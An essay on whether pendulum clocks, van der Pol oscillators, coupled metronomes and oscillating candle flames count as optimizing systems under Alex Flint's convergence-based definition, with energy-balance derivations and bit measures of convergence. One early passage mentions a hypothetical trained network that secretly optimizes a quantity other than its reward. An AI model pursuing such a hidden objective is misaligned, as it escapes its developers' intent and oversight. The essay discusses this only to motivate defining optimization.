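# Clocks and other self-sustained oscillators as tests of definitions of optimization

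## What an optimizing system is said to be

An optimizing system is one that tends to move from many starting states towards a small set of target states, even if something disturbs it on the way. The term comes from Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020), an essay on how to describe optimization as a physical process. Flint's examples include computer programs, trees and teams of people. Many simple machines behave similarly, though, and clocks are probably the clearest case.

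A push to the pendulum of a running clock makes its swing wider or narrower for a while, but the swing then returns to its previous width. This happens because the escapement, the part that lets the gears advance one step per swing, also gives the pendulum a small push each time. A wide swing loses more energy to friction than these pushes put back, and a narrow swing loses less. A building project also recovers from disturbances. If somebody removes a wall overnight, the builders put it up again and the house still matches the plan. Most people would say that the builders are trying to achieve something, but few would say so of the clock. The puzzle is how the two differ, since both return to their course after a disturbance.

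A definition of optimization that rests on this kind of recovery is convergence-based. To apply one, an observer only needs to know where the system ends up from various starting points and whether it still ends up there after a disturbance. The observer does not need to know the system's goal or what it computes.

### Why look for a definition without an agent

In mathematics, optimization means finding the input that makes a function's value as large or as small as possible. It is much less clear what it means for a physical thing to optimize. People who work on AI safety care about the question because they expect the danger from powerful AI to come from its ability to push the world strongly in some direction. There is still no accepted formal definition, according to *Defining optimization*, a reference page from Dovetail, a group that studies the mathematical foundations of agency.

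An earlier proposal, in Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), started from an agent and its preferences. Yudkowsky ranked all possible outcomes by how much the agent would like them, counted those at least as good as the actual outcome, and divided by the total number. A smaller fraction means more optimization. He expressed the result in bits, as the base-two logarithm of one over the fraction, so hitting a one-in-a-million target counts for about 20 bits. The calculation requires someone to specify an agent and its preference ordering first.

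Much formal work on AI also starts by separating the agent from its surroundings. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this standard picture with AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal agent, which at each step sends an action to the environment and receives an observation and a reward. In a later essay, *Beware over-use of the agent model*, Flint grants that this is a good abstraction but objects to relying on it alone, since someone with only one model of a thing cannot easily tell which features belong to the thing and which to the model.

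A definition that starts from a line between agent and environment is also of little practical help when nobody has drawn that line. In *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, Filan imagines a programmer who trains a neural network to earn high reward in some environment. Unknown to the programmer, the network picks its actions by optimizing some other quantity, which has so far correlated with the reward but may later diverge from it. Krakovna and Kumar (2021), in *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life*, similarly expect that agents may emerge in systems where nobody designed how they would interact with the rest of the world. Altair's *My research agenda in agent foundations* lists the resulting problem of how to tell whether a machine-learning system is, or contains, an optimizer.

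A definition of optimization can easily include too much. If a thing optimizes a quantity to the extent that the quantity would be much lower without it, then a bottle cap optimizes for water staying in the bottle, and a person's liver optimizes for their bank balance, because without it they would die and stop earning. Filan gave both examples and concluded that a good definition should refer to a system's internal workings, ideally so that one could check for optimization without running the system. Flint instead defined optimization by outward behavior, using the tendency of the whole system rather than the contribution of one part.

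### Flint's definition

Flint defines an optimizing system as one that tends to evolve towards a target set from any starting point in a larger set, the basin of attraction, and continues towards the same target set despite perturbations. A perturbation is a change that comes from outside while the system is running. The system includes both whatever does the optimizing and whatever is optimized, and the definition doesn't require telling them apart.

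Flint's first example is a short program that computes the square root of two. The function (x² − 2)² equals zero when x is √2 and is greater than zero on either side, so the program can find the root by moving downhill. At each step, it calculates the slope, 4x(x² − 2), at its current estimate x and subtracts one thousandth of the slope from x. At an estimate of 1, the slope is −4, so the next estimate is 1.004. Close to the root, each step removes about 1.6% of the remaining error.

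If someone interrupts the program and overwrites the estimate with 10, the next two estimates are roughly 6.08 and 5.23, and the program then continues down to √2. The interruption changes the route and the number of steps but not the final answer. This is unusual, because most programs crash or give a wrong result if someone overwrites an important variable in the middle of a run. In terms of the definition's three parts, the basin is the set of estimates from which the program reaches the root, the target set contains only the root, and the perturbation is the overwriting.

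The program as printed does not converge from every starting value, although Flint writes that the initial estimate can be any number. It reaches √2 from any starting value above zero and below about 15.9. From the matching range of negative values it reaches −√2, whose square is also two. From starting values beyond about 22.4 in either direction, each step overshoots by more than the last, and the estimate grows without limit. The example still holds, since Flint says that every basin has an outer edge, and here we can calculate where it is.

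Flint's second example is a team of builders in a sealed chamber with food, sleeping quarters, materials, a source of power and a blueprint. The basin contains all the arrangements of the chamber that include people able to work and usable materials, and the target set contains the arrangements in which a house matching the blueprint stands. If someone drops in at night and takes down a wall, they have perturbed the system, and the builders repair the damage the next day. But a disturbance that kills the builders or destroys the materials takes the system out of its basin.

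Food in a sealed chamber eventually runs out, so strictly speaking the builders' tendency is temporary. Flint does not see this as a serious problem, and suggests either assuming an outside supply of power or asking only what the system does up to some chosen time. Any machine that somebody has to wind needs the same allowance. Flint gives no threshold for how much smaller than the basin the target set has to be, and treats optimization as a matter of degree.

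Three measures describe how optimizing systems differ:

- **Robustness** is the number of ways in which one can disturb a system without changing where it tends to go, together with the size of the disturbances it can absorb. The square-root program tolerates changes to its estimate but few changes to its code.
- **Duality** is the extent to which one can divide the system into a part that optimizes and a part that undergoes optimization. The builders and their bricks divide fairly cleanly, whereas in a growing tree, another of Flint's examples, there is no such division.
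- **Retargetability** is how easily a small change gives the system a different target while leaving it equally robust. Replace the 2 with a 3 in the line that computes the slope, and the program finds √3 just as reliably.

It may be hard for a system to score high on all three. Krakovna and Kumar point out that if a small change can give a system a new target, an accidental change of the same kind can too, so the system is to that extent less robust in reaching its original target.

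### A ball in a valley

Flint's vocabulary comes largely from dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of how things change over time according to fixed rules. A ball rolling in a valley illustrates the main terms.

The ball's state is everything one needs to know now to work out what it will do next. It consists of position and velocity, because a ball at rest on the slope will move differently from one shooting up through the same point. The state space is the set of all such combinations. Friction slows the ball until it lies still at the lowest point. That resting state is an attractor, meaning that nearby states approach it and then stay close to it. The basin of attraction is the set of all starting states from which the ball ends up there. It includes every resting position inside the valley, as well as moving states in which the ball is too slow to escape over the rim. If the valley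 is one meter deep, a ball at the bottom needs a speed of roughly four meters per second to get out. A gentler kick is a perturbation from which it recovers.

The target set in Flint's definition is what mathematicians call an attractor, as Flint acknowledges. One reviewer, commenting beneath the essay, added that the clause about perturbations is redundant, because a push that leaves the system inside its basin gives it a new starting state from which it converges as before. This is right as long as the state includes everything the push can alter. If the state of the square-root program is only its current estimate, then rewriting its code changes something outside the state, and knowing the basin does not help predict what happens next. Flint addresses this by describing the whole physical computer, including the code.

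By this standard the ball in its valley is an optimizing system, though a weak one, as Flint acknowledges. Heylighen (2022), in *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, tries to exclude such cases. He also identifies goals with attractors, and derives from this several traditional marks of goal-directed behavior, including equifinality, the tendency to reach the same end from different beginnings. But he requires the attractor to be far from equilibrium, so that the system keeps going only while energy flows through it. Cool, Hartl and colleagues (2026), in *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent*, report his reason: a ball returning to the bottom of a bowl does not show what we would intuitively call goal-directedness. They think the restriction excludes too much, since some simulated systems recover from disturbances in complicated ways without having anything that corresponds to energy.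 For clocks it excludes too little, since a running clock depends on a flow of energy and so meets the requirement.

### When the attractor is a loop

A freely swinging pendulum behaves much like the ball. It loses energy to friction and comes to rest hanging straight down. *Attractors*, a 1998 page by Heylighen on Principia Cybernetica Web, contrasts this with the pendulum of a clock, which a spring supplies with energy and which settles into a regular swing that does not die away. On a plot of angle against speed, the free pendulum traces a spiral into a single point. The clock's pendulum settles into the same closed loop from wider or narrower swings, as long as the narrow swings are large enough to work the escapement. Mathematicians call an isolated loop of this kind a limit cycle.

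Flint allows for limit cycles in a brief remark, describing a system that keeps passing through a sequence of states that all belong to the target set. The remark's example, a satellite in orbit, is a poor one because a nudged satellite stays in its new orbit and has no tendency to return to the old one, as Flint correctly observes elsewhere in the same essay. The neighboring orbits are also closed loops, and none of them attracts the others.

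When the target set is a loop, the pendulum reaches it by getting onto the loop. It then keeps moving through the states in that set, without settling in any one of them, for as long as the energy lasts.

Recovery also becomes less complete. After a push, the pendulum regains its old width of swing and rhythm, but it may be a fraction of a second ahead of or behind where it would have been. An oscillator's phase is how far through its cycle it is at a given moment, and nothing inside an ordinary clock restores the phase after a push. Cool and colleagues found something comparable in Lenia, a computer simulation in which patterns of active cells hold together and glide across a grid. When they blocked information from a small patch of a pattern, the pattern often regained its shape but set off in a new direction. They call heading a "free variable", meaning that it can change while the pattern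 remains on its attractor. Phase is likewise a free variable of a clock. Whether a clock has fully recovered therefore depends on whether the target is the loop itself or a particular place on the loop at a particular time.

People have responded to cases like the clock in at least five ways. Some accept that the clock is an optimizing system and see no harm in saying so. Others deny that going round a loop can amount to having a goal. A third response is that a goal requires more than recovery from disturbance, and a fourth is that a real agent has to adapt, learn or compute. Finally, some philosophers hold that whether a system has a goal depends on the best explanation of what it does, so the shape of its motion alone could never settle the question.

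## How clocks, metronomes and flames settle into a steady motion

All five responses have to fit what a clock does after a push, which depends mostly on the escapement. A grandfather clock is a convenient example because its parts are large and slow. *The pendulum clock* (Denny, 2002) analyzes one whose pendulum is about a meter long and takes two seconds to swing across and back.

### One swing of an escapement clock

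In a pendulum clock, a weight hangs on a cord wrapped around a spindle. As the weight sinks, it turns the spindle, and gears pass the motion to the escape wheel, a toothed wheel near the pendulum. The weight has no rhythm of its own and would fall straight to the bottom of the case if nothing blocked the wheel. The anchor, a curved piece of metal with an arm at each end, rocks from side to side with the pendulum, and one arm or the other is nearly always in the way of a tooth.

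Suppose the pendulum is at the far left of its swing. A tooth presses against one arm and can't move, so the wheel stands still. As the pendulum comes back towards the middle, the arm slides out from under the tooth. This is called unlocking, and the pendulum loses a little energy to it because the two surfaces rub. The tooth then slides across the sloping tip of the arm and pushes it aside, which gives the pendulum its impulse, a small push in the direction it is already moving. When the tooth drops off the tip, the wheel turns freely for a moment until a different tooth lands on the other arm. This landing is called locking, and it makes the tick. The pendulum carries on to the far right, losing energy to the air, to its suspension and to the tooth rubbing on the arm. On the way back the same things happen with the arms swapped. Each release moves the second hand by one sixtieth of a turn.

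George Graham introduced this design, called the dead-beat escapement, in 1721. In older anchor escapements, the arm drove the wheel backwards a little after each landing, so the hands visibly recoiled. According to Denny, a recoil escapement slows the pendulum during one half of the cycle and speeds it up during the other, and the clock keeps going only if the gain is larger than the loss.

In both designs, the pendulum's position determines when it is pushed. Jenkins (2011), in *Self-oscillation*, treats this as the defining feature of self-sustained oscillators: the power source has no matching rhythm, and the oscillation controls when the power acts on it. A playground swing pushed by a parent is different because the parent has to supply the rhythm. Solanki, Cabot and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum Synchronization*, add that the size and period of a self-sustained oscillation depend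 on how the device is built, not on how it was started.

### Why the swing settles at one width

No part of the escapement measures how wide the pendulum swings. The width settles anyway, and tracking the energy shows why.

For each tooth that passes, the weight sinks by the same small distance and gives up the same amount of energy. Much of this goes to friction in the gears, and Denny takes 25% as a typical efficiency. Assume that the pendulum's share is constant, and write ΔE for the energy it gains in one full period. The losses behave differently, because friction takes a roughly fixed fraction of whatever energy the pendulum has. Engineers express how slowly an oscillation dies away with a number Q, defined so that a pendulum with energy E loses 2πE/Q per period. If Q is 1000, the loss is about 0.63% per period. The energy one period later is then

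E(next) = E − 2πE/Q + ΔE.

The energy stays the same from one period to the next when the loss equals the gain, which happens at E = QΔE/2π. Call this value E*. Subtracting E* from both sides of the equation gives the rule for any deviation from it:

E(next) − E* = (1 − 2π/Q)(E − E*).

So each period multiplies the deviation by 1 − 2π/Q, whether the swing was too wide or too narrow. With Q = 1000, the factor is 0.9937, and the deviation falls to 1/e (about 37%) of its initial size in 159 periods, or 5.3 minutes for a pendulum with a two-second period.

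Suppose a push makes the pendulum's swing 10% wider. Energy is proportional to the square of the swing's width, so if the pendulum normally has 100 units of energy, it now has 121. It loses 0.76 units per period, while the escapement still supplies only 0.63. A pendulum whose swing is 10% too narrow has 81 units and loses only 0.51 per period, so it gains energy. After 5.3 minutes the wide swing is still nearly 4% too wide, and after half an hour it is less than 0.05% too wide.

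Denny's own model assumes that the escapement adds a fixed amount of speed per cycle, not a fixed amount of energy. If x is the pendulum's speed at the bottom of its swing, then x(next) = rx + k, where k is the added speed and r is the fraction of speed that survives friction. The speed settles at k/(1 − r). Deviations shrink by a factor of e^(−π/Q) per period, which is half the rate in the energy model, so with Q = 1000 they take 10.6 minutes to fall to 1/e of their initial size. They shrink more slowly because the same increase in speed adds more energy to a fast pendulum than to a slow one, so a wide swing gains more energy as well as losing more. In *The thermodynamics of clocks* (2020), the escapement also does more work when the swing is larger.

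The conclusion holds under either assumption, though it is hard to say which is closer to a given clock. Solanki and colleagues give the general condition that the energy supplied must exceed the energy lost below the settled width and be less than it above. Denny checked his result with a simulation in which friction was far stronger than in a real clock. He released the pendulum at 10 degrees, and it spiraled in to a loop that reached 9.1 degrees on one side and 8.2 on the other. With that much friction, each period removes about a fifth of the deviation.

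Friction therefore makes the clock recover. Without it, every impulse would add to the last and the swing would keep growing. Clockmakers want as little friction as possible, to reduce wear and improve accuracy, but a pendulum with less friction takes longer to return to its usual width of swing. Denny writes that a grandfather clock's pendulum would swing for a few hours without the weight, which suggests a Q of several thousand. At Q = 5000, the recovery time in the energy model is nearly half an hour.

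### When the first swing is too small

The equations above hold only if the pendulum gets its impulse every time. The anchor releases a tooth only if it rocks far enough, so a pendulum whose swing is below some minimum width gets no impulse. The rule then becomes E(next) = E − 2πE/Q, and the pendulum comes to rest.

Suppose a clock's pendulum normally swings 3 degrees to either side and must swing 2 degrees to release a tooth. A pendulum started at slightly more than 2 degrees gains more energy than it loses, and with Q = 1000 it returns to within 2% of its normal swing in about a quarter of an hour. A pendulum started at slightly less than 2 degrees gets no push, and its swing shrinks to a tenth of its starting width in about 24 minutes. The clock therefore has two attractors, the running loop and the state of rest, and the 2-degree swing is the boundary between their basins. At that boundary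 the pendulum has 44% of its normal energy, so a disturbance that removes more than 56% stops the clock.

The clock then stays stopped until someone moves the pendulum by hand, even though the weight is still high and pulling on the gears. Denny's formula does not reproduce this because it adds the speed k in every cycle, however small the swing, so even a pendulum at rest would start by itself. The minimum swing also matters when clocks disturb each other. *Synchronization of Huygens' clocks and the Poincare method* (2011) is a mathematical study of two clocks on a shared frame. If the model includes a minimum swing, the slow rise and fall of the swings as the clocks interact may stop one of them.

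### The van der Pol oscillator

Physicists often replace the escapement with something smoother. In the 1920s the Dutch physicist Balthasar van der Pol was studying electrical circuits built around triodes, an early kind of vacuum tube, and arrived at an equation that is now the standard example of a self-sustained oscillator. In its simplest form it is

x″ − μ(1 − x²)x′ + x = 0.

Here x is the displacement (for van der Pol it was a voltage), x′ is its rate of change, x″ is its acceleration, and μ is a positive number. Without the middle term, the equation would describe a weight bouncing on a frictionless spring. The middle term acts like friction when x is above 1 or below −1. Between those values it does the reverse and speeds the motion up. Small oscillations stay between −1 and 1, so they gain energy and grow, while large ones shrink because they lose more energy on the outer parts of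 their path than they gain in the middle.

If μ is small, the same accounting of energy as for the clock gives the settled size. Multiplying the equation by x′ shows that the energy, (x² + x′²)/2, changes at the rate μ(1 − x²)x′². Over a single cycle the motion is almost a pure wave, x = A cos t, where A is the amplitude. Putting this into the expression and averaging over the cycle gives a supply of μA²/2 and a loss of μA⁴/8, which are equal when A = 2. Since the energy of the wave is A²/2, the amplitude itself obeys

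dA/dt = (μA/2)(1 − A²/4).

Jenkins derives the same equation in a slightly different way. The right-hand side is positive for amplitudes between 0 and 2 and negative above 2, so A grows or shrinks toward 2. Close to that value, a deviation shrinks at the rate μ. One cycle lasts about 2π units of time, so each cycle multiplies the deviation by e^(−2πμ). For μ = 0.1 the factor is 0.53, so each cycle removes almost half of the deviation.

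For larger deviations, one can solve the amplitude equation exactly. With μ = 0.1, an oscillation that starts at an amplitude of 0.1, a twentieth of its final value, takes about 13 cycles to reach 1.9. One that starts at 4 falls to 2.1 in a little over three cycles.

The averaging fails when μ is large. The motion then consists of slow drifts separated by sudden jumps, and the period grows to about 1.6μ. Van der Pol and his colleague Johannes van der Mark used oscillations of this kind to model the heartbeat. Jenkins reports a proof that the equation always has exactly one limit cycle, and that all solutions tend towards it except exact rest, where x and x′ are both zero and remain zero. No real device would stay at rest for long, because the slightest disturbance sets off a growing oscillation.

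The main difference from a clock is that a van der Pol oscillator is unstable at rest. It therefore has only one attractor, whose basin includes every state except rest. Jenkins writes that self-oscillators in general approach the same cycle whatever their starting state, and that this robustness accounts for their technological value. A pendulum clock does so only if its first swing is wide enough.

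### A pendulum without friction

A pendulum with neither friction nor an escapement also swings regularly, and undisturbed it might look just like the pendulum of a clock. Unlike a clock's pendulum, though, it keeps whatever energy a push leaves it with, so a push that widens its swing by 10% widens it permanently. In the energy equation, the loss and the gain are both zero, so E(next) = E for every value of E.

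In state space, the possible motions form a continuous family of nested closed loops. As with a satellite's orbits, none attracts its neighbors. The definition of a limit cycle excludes such families by requiring an isolated loop. The van der Pol equation with μ = 0 gives a similar family, made up of circles. Solanki and colleagues likewise use a frictionless weight on a spring as their counterexample to self-sustained oscillation, because the size of its oscillation depends on the strength of the initial kick.

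As the states in a small patch of the frictionless pendulum's state space evolve, the patch stretches and bends, but its area never changes. This follows from Liouville's theorem, and it means that a broad set of starting states can't shrink onto a smaller target set. The restriction doesn't apply to a pendulum clock, because the clock loses energy to friction. It then needs a supply of energy to keep it from coming to rest.

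### Why nothing corrects the phase

Pendulum clocks in general show a lasting shift in phase after a push, because the forces on the pendulum depend on its angle, its speed and the position of the wheels, but not on the time. If two identical clocks are swinging at their normal width, with one a tenth of a second ahead of the other, both are already on the loop where gains and losses balance, and both go round it at the same rate. An hour later the gap is still a tenth of a second. One clock could catch up only if some force depended on the difference between them, and there is no such force if they hang on separate walls.

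Because such a gap neither shrinks nor grows, Solanki and colleagues call the phase "neutrally stable". *Mathematical frameworks for oscillatory network dynamics in neuroscience* (2015), a review of oscillators in the brain, includes this property in its definition of a limit-cycle oscillator. Each independent direction in which the system can be pushed has an exponent, the rate at which a small deviation in that direction grows or shrinks. The exponent is exactly zero along the loop and negative in every other direction. The van der Pol oscillator has two such directions, and for small μ their exponents are 0 and −μ.

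How far a push shifts the phase depends on when it arrives. A light tap at the bottom of the swing, in the direction of motion, speeds the pendulum up and widens its swing but hardly shifts its phase. The same tap at the end of the swing, where the pendulum is momentarily still, hardly changes the width but moves the pendulum forwards or backwards in its cycle. The phase can shift further as the swing returns to its usual width, because wide swings of a real pendulum take slightly longer than narrow ones.

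Mathematicians extend the idea of phase to states off the loop. *Phase reduction approach to synchronization of nonlinear oscillators* (2017) explains the convention, in which a state anywhere in the basin has the same phase as the point on the loop whose motion it eventually matches. The permanent effect of a push is then the difference between the phases just before and just after it, which for a clock is a lasting error in the time it shows.

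Nothing inside the oscillator holds its phase in place, so even a weak periodic force from outside can pull the oscillator into step if the two frequencies are close enough. Solanki and colleagues find that, for the van der Pol oscillator, the force has to be stronger the more the frequencies differ. Two oscillators can also synchronize each other, as Christiaan Huygens discovered in the 17th century with two pendulum clocks on a common base. The clocks settled into swinging in opposite directions, and after a disturbance they returned to this pattern in about half an hour.

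### Two metronomes on a board

Metronomes make the effect much easier to see. In *Synchronization of metronomes*, Pantaleone (2002) put two small wind-up metronomes on a light wooden board and laid the board across two empty soda cans so that it could roll from side to side. Both ran at 208 ticks a minute, or 104 full swings, since a metronome ticks twice per swing. A spring powers each one through an escapement, and the pendulum normally swings about 45 degrees to either side.

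Pantaleone models each metronome as a van der Pol oscillator. The van der Pol term speeds the pendulum up when its angle is below about 22.5 degrees and slows it down beyond that, so the swing settles at roughly twice this angle. Another term represents the board, which moves a couple of millimeters as the pendulums swing and pushes back on both of them. Pantaleone set the strength of the van der Pol term, μ, to 0.010 to fit his measurements of how pairs of metronomes fell into step. If this value is right, a small error in the width of a single metronome's swing on a firm table would shrink to 1/e of its original size in about 16 swings, or 9 seconds. He did not measure that recovery directly.

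In one experiment Pantaleone started the pendulums half a cycle apart, with natural frequencies that differed by about one part in a thousand, and recorded the ticks with a microphone. The metronomes' relative timing hardly changed at first, then shifted faster and faster, and after some tens of seconds they were ticking almost together. The one with the higher natural frequency stayed slightly ahead. When he increased the difference in frequency, the lag grew, and beyond a certain difference the metronomes never locked. On a wet surface, where the cans stuck and rolled less freely, the metronomes locked half a cycle apart, much like Huygens's clocks. In the model, the gap between uncoupled metronomes grows at a constant rate.

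The board lets the two metronomes correct a difference in phase between them, but not an error in the phase they share. If someone held both pendulums for a quarter of a second and then released them with the same motion as before, they would still tick together, but a quarter of a second late.

Pantaleone says that the van der Pol term describes the escapement only crudely. He saw the metronomes synchronize from every starting position with swings wide enough to engage the escapement, a condition the term leaves out. *Synchronization of clocks and metronomes* (2020) replaces the smooth term with sudden impulses, and *Synchronization and oscillation quenching in interacting metronomes on a movable platform* (2023) compares several descriptions of the escapement's push. With the more realistic descriptions, a metronome has two stable states, swinging and rest, as in the energy argument for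 a clock with a minimum swing. The van der Pol model describes well enough how a running metronome recovers, but it overstates how many starting states lead to running.

### Candles, alone and in bundles

A single candle in still air usually burns steadily, and the flickering people notice is often due to drafts. The flame's height and temperature stay nearly constant while wax vapor and oxygen flow in and heat and exhaust gases flow out. In state space, this steady flame is a single point rather than the loop of a self-sustained oscillation. Unlike a ball resting in a valley, the flame needs this flow to persist. It recovers after a gentle puff bends it, but a hard puff puts it out.

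In *Oscillation and Synchronization in the Combustion of Candles* (2009), Kitahata, Taguchi and colleagues found that a single candle burned with a stable flame, while the merged flame of three candles pulsed regularly, typically at around 10 cycles per second. They then placed two sets of three candles near each other, treating each set as one oscillator. The two flames rose and fell together at short distances and alternated at larger ones.

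Whether candle flames oscillate depends on the oxygen level as well as the number of candles. In *Flickering candle flames and their collective behavior*, Gergely, Sándor and colleagues (2022) burned candles in a tube in which they could control the mixture of oxygen and nitrogen. A single flame showed no regular rhythm in ordinary air, which is 21% oxygen, but oscillated 11.54 times per second at 70% oxygen. A ring of 14 candles oscillated 8.05 times per second in ordinary air and stopped oscillating above 90% oxygen. Changing the oxygen level can therefore switch the same candles between settling to a point and settling to a loop.

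What drives the oscillation is less clear. Kitahata and colleagues proposed a model in which the temperature of the flame and the oxygen inside it change over time. Burning heats the flame but uses up oxygen, and fresh oxygen takes time to arrive. The model has limit cycles, but Gergely and colleagues point out that it predicts faster flickering for larger bundles, whereas they measured slower flickering in both compact bundles and rings. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *Frequency and Phase Characteristics of Candle Flame Oscillation*, also found that the frequency falls as the number of candles rises. Gergely and colleagues changed the equations to fit. *Oscillation and collective behavior in convective flows* (2021) raises the possibility that the flame merely creates a rising stream of hot gas, and that an instability in the stream causes the oscillation.

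Some flames have both kinds of attractor under the same conditions. Araya, Ito and Kitahata (2021), in *Bifurcation structure of the flame oscillation*, simulated a flame while slowly raising and then lowering its maximum temperature. Over part of the range, the flame burned steadily on the way up but oscillated on the way down, so its state depended on its history. They also filmed real flames on ethanol-soaked porous wicks 8 to 28 millimeters in diameter. A flame on a 12-millimeter wick burned steadily, one on a 28-millimeter wick oscillated at about 10 cycles per second, and some flames switched back and forth spontaneously. Araya and colleagues take the switching as a sign that both states are stable and that small random fluctuations can carry the flame from one to the other. A pendulum clock can also either stay at rest or swing steadily, but the threshold between these states is usually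 too far from its normal swing for small fluctuations to stop it, and fluctuations that small will not restart it.

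## What the definition says about a clock

A clock that recovers from a push is a good candidate for an optimizing system, but it has to meet every part of the definition. In *The ground of optimization*, Flint insists on analyzing a complete physical system, so that nothing left out of the analysis is doing the optimizing. For a clock, that system is the pendulum, anchor, gears, hands, weight and case, and the air the pendulum moves through.

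### A wound clock, part by part

The state space contains every possible arrangement of all this matter. Most details of the arrangement hardly affect the swing, and four quantities are enough for most purposes: the pendulum's angle, its speed, the position of the escape wheel and the height of the weight.

The target set contains the states in which the pendulum is on its usual loop. The clock as a whole never returns to the same state, because the weight sinks a little with each tick, so the target set must include every position of the hands and every height of the weight above the floor of the case. Flint allows for this, since some of the essay's examples converge in some dimensions but not others.

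The basin contains the states in which the parts are intact, the weight is off the floor, and the pendulum swings widely enough to release a tooth but not so widely that it hits the case. The clock that normally swings 3 degrees to either side needs a swing of at least 2. If its case leaves room for 8, the basin is the ring between the circles of radius 2 and 8 on a plot of angle against speed, with the speed scaled so that a steady swing traces a circle. The target is the circle of radius 3. If any swing within 1% of the normal width counts as on target, the basin has about 167 times the area of the target set.

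Most pushes leave the pendulum inside that ring, and moving the hands to a different time also leaves the clock in its basin. Holding the pendulum motionless, cutting the cord, or bending a tooth of the escape wheel takes the clock out of the basin.

A lasting change to the parts can stop the clock or change the width of its swing. The pendulum's settled energy is proportional to Q, and at the narrowest swing that releases a tooth, the pendulum has 44% of its normal energy. If dirt adds enough friction to lower Q from 1000 to below about 440, the settled swing is too narrow and the clock stops. Replacing the weight with one less than 44% as heavy also stops the clock, provided that the gears still pass on the same share of the energy. Milder changes leave the clock running with a different swing width. It then converges to a different loop, so strictly speaking it has not kept its original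 target.

The remaining condition is a time limit or an outside supply of energy. Suppose the clock runs for eight days on one winding. It returns to its loop within half an hour of most pushes, so a limit of one week leaves it ample time. Over a month, the target becomes the state of rest, because an unattended clock will have run down by then whatever its starting state.

With the limit set at a week, the clock is an optimizing system by Flint's definition. It has a basin, a much smaller target set inside it, and a tendency to move from the basin to the target set despite a fair range of disturbances.

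### How robust it is, and which part drives it

Flint describes a gradual series of systems that starts with a ball in a valley and ends with the same ball plus a robot trying to get it to the bottom. If someone builds a barrier across the slope, the ball alone stops behind it, whereas a capable robot lifts it over. A clock is close to the ball's end of the series. If a finger stops the pendulum in the middle of its swing, nothing in the mechanism starts it again. Adding an owner who restarts and winds the clock makes the combined system far more robust, but most of that robustness comes from the owner. The robot is more fragile than the clock in one way, because changing a single bit in its memory might disable it, while no change that small would stop a clock.

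Duality, or how cleanly the clock divides into a part that optimizes and a part that is optimized, is harder to judge. Flint's example of a clear division is a robot moving a vase. Shifting the vase partway through barely changes where it ends up, but slight damage to the robot can ruin the process. By that test, the weight and the escapement are the part that optimizes and the pendulum is the part that is optimized, since the clock recovers from a push to the pendulum but not from a bent tooth in the escapement.

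A clockmaker might well say the opposite, since the pendulum makes the gears advance evenly. The escapement acts on the pendulum if the target is a steady swing, but the pendulum acts on the gears if the target is steady movement of the hands. Friction is a further complication, because the air helps bring a wide swing back down, yet nobody would naturally call it part of the engine.

Flint thinks that the question of which part of a system does the optimizing sometimes has no answer, and compares it to asking whether a planet or its star does the orbiting. A clock is easier to divide into parts than a tree, because the part that stores the energy and the part that sets the rhythm are easy to identify. But no part does the optimizing alone, so the clock's duality is moderate at most.

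### Why a clock is a better example than a satellite

Flint uses a satellite as the example of a limit cycle, but also concludes that a satellite is not an optimizing system. These contradict each other, because under the definition anything that returns to a limit cycle after a push would be an optimizing system.

The satellite doesn't qualify because a push changes its orbit permanently, if we ignore the thin air at that height. For example, speeding up a satellite in a circular orbit 400 kilometers up by 10 meters per second raises the far side of its orbit by about 35 kilometers and makes each trip around the Earth about 22 seconds longer. The satellite then falls another 22 seconds behind its old schedule on every orbit, whereas a clock's delay or advance after a push stops growing once the swing has settled.

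The mistake is understandable, because a satellite and a clock both repeat the same motion until something disturbs them. They behave differently only after a push, which is the case the definition is about. A pendulum clock would have been the right example. One reader of the essay pointed out that a satellite with thrusters that steer it back to its assigned orbit would also have worked.

### How strongly an oscillator converges

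Flint treats optimization as a matter of degree but gives no unit for it. Yudkowsky's bits, from *Measuring Optimization Power*, are an obvious candidate if closeness to the target set replaces an agent's preferences. The calculation is easiest for a van der Pol oscillator with a small μ, because its loop is almost a circle of radius 2 on a plot of x against x′. With μ = 0.01, the loop stays within 0.007 of that circle.

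Suppose the oscillator may start anywhere within a distance of 10 from the center of the plot, and counts as having arrived when it is within 0.02 of the circle. The starting disc has an area of 100π. The target is a ring between radius 1.98 and radius 2.02, with an area of π(2.02² − 1.98²) = 0.16π. The disc is 625 times as large as the ring, so the oscillator scores log₂ 625, or about 9.3 bits. A few starting states very near the center take a long time to leave it, but 99.99% of the disc reaches the ring within about 160 cycles.

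A weight on a spring with ordinary friction converges to a single point instead. With the same starting disc and tolerance, its target is a disc of radius 0.02, which has 1/250,000 of the starting disc's area. That gives 17.9 bits, which is 8.6 more than for the oscillator. The difference arises because the oscillator's phase is not fixed, so it may be anywhere in the ring, which has 400 times the area of the weight's target.

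With μ = 0, the disc of radius 10 rotates without shrinking, so the score is zero bits. This is the right score for a frictionless oscillator, which never recovers from a push.

The figures depend heavily on the choices that went into them:

| Radius of starting disc | Tolerance | Shrinkage to the loop | Bits | Shrinkage to a point | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.02 | 625 | 9.3 | 250,000 | 17.9 |
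| 10 | 0.2 | 62.5 | 6.0 | 2,500 | 11.3 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 6,250 | 12.6 | 25,000,000 | 24.6 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 56 | 5.8 | 22,500 | 14.5 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 62,500 | 15.9 | 25,000,000 | 24.6 |

The tolerance of 0.002 requires a smaller μ so that the loop still fits inside the ring. Halving the tolerance adds one bit for the loop and two for the point, because the ring shrinks only in width while the small disc shrinks in both dimensions. Doubling the radius of the starting disc adds two bits in both cases.

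Nothing about the oscillator itself makes one row more correct than another. An ideal oscillator approaches its loop forever without reaching it, so the tolerance depends on how close the observer requires it to get, or perhaps on the amount of noise in a real device. The choice of starting disc is even more arbitrary. The van der Pol oscillator approaches its loop from every state except exact rest, so its true basin has infinite area, which makes the ratio infinite too.

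*Motivations for the Definition of an Optimisation Space* tries to solve this problem by comparing probabilities instead of sizes. Counting states doesn't help in an infinite space, because a small neighborhood of the square root of two contains as many numbers as the whole positive line. Under the essay's proposal, if the system was likely to be in the target set anyway, its arrival there is not evidence of optimization, however few states the set contains.

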